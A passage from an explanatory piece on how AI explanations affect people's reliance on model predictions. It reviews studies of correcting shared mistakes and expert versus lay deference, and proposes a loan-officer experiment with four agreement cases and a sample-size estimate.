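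In the income task, which had two possible answers, participants had sometimes agreed with the AI when both were wrong. Feature weights led people to correct 1 of 25 of these mistakes, and similar cases led them to correct 6 of 21. When both had been right, feature weights led people to abandon 4 of 48 correct answers, and similar cases led them to abandon none of 47. Feature weights, the usual form of factual explanation, did slightly more harm than good here after an agreement.

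These counts are small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues describe their own statistics as exploratory. The study also had no group that saw the AI's predictions without explanations. Some participants would have changed their answers the second time anyway, and others would have followed the prediction without an explanation.

### Experts and lay people

If people need knowledge of the task to catch a mistake, experts should catch more of them. Medical research seems to partly support this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which lay people who saw explanations were more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But it also reports that almost every type of explanation has affected how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

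A bank should be careful about applying results from tests on members of the public to its loan officers. Conversely, an explanation that experienced officers use well could mislead a trainee, or an applicant who cannot judge whether the model's reasons make sense.

A system could also choose explanations based on how much a person trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments that tested this and measured over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Supporting explanations made people less likely to reject good advice when their trust was low. Counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation, made people less likely to accept bad advice when they rated their trust at 8 or more out of 10. Decisions became more accurate in almost all settings tested. This is some of the better evidence that the choice of explanation can improve reliance rather than just increase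 it, though the system adapted to people's trust, not to the output they expected.

### A study that would test the rule

None of these experiments fully tests the two-part rule. A full test would record people's expectations and include some disagreements in which the person was right and some in which the model was right.

A bank could run such a study with past loans for which it knows whether the borrower repaid. Loan officers would first review all the applications without the model's output, predicting what the model will do and saying what the bank should do. Researchers need the second answer to judge how much the officers rely on the model. Later, the officers would see the same applications in a new order, with the model's output and perhaps an explanation, and make a final decision. Chen, Liao and colleagues used this two-stage order partly because people who have just committed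 to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Their participants often didn't recognise the repeated cases.

To keep the analysis simple, the model should choose only between approving and declining. The cases then fall into four groups, and a good explanation has a different job in each:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer agreed** | Leave a correct decision alone | Reveal a shared mistake |
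| **Officer disagreed** | Persuade the officer to switch | Help the officer stand firm |

The bottom row shows the 30 disagreements from the example. The top right cell is the easiest to overlook, and in that case giving no explanation after an agreement could do harm.

The researchers would randomly assign officers to see no explanation, a factual explanation or a targeted counterfactual, and each officer would get the same kind whether they agreed or disagreed with the model. After an agreement, the counterfactual would show the smallest change to the application that leads to the other output. If the rule is right, factual explanations should do better after agreements and counterfactuals after disagreements. The explanations should be about equally long, so that length can't account for the result. The researchers should also show officers a few applications a second time without any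 model output, to measure how often officers change their minds anyway.

Researchers should test understanding separately at the end, without outputs or explanations on the screen. Officers would predict the model's decisions on new applications and on changed versions of ones they had seen, including some close to the decision boundary. They could also choose which of several changes would reverse a decision, as students did in the study by Kölmel and colleagues. Researchers should collect satisfaction ratings last and report them on their own, not as a sign of understanding.

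The hardest part is getting enough disagreements in which the model is wrong. Suppose each officer judges 40 applications and disagrees with the model on 12, and the model is wrong on 4 of those. In these 4 cases, suppose officers without explanations switch to the model's wrong answer 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an explanation that lowers this to 40%, the study would need about 40 officers in each group, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same officer. Detecting a drop to 50% would take about 155 per group. The researchers could use fewer officers by including more cases that the model gets wrong, but if they include too many, officers will learn to distrust a model that is more reliable in practice.
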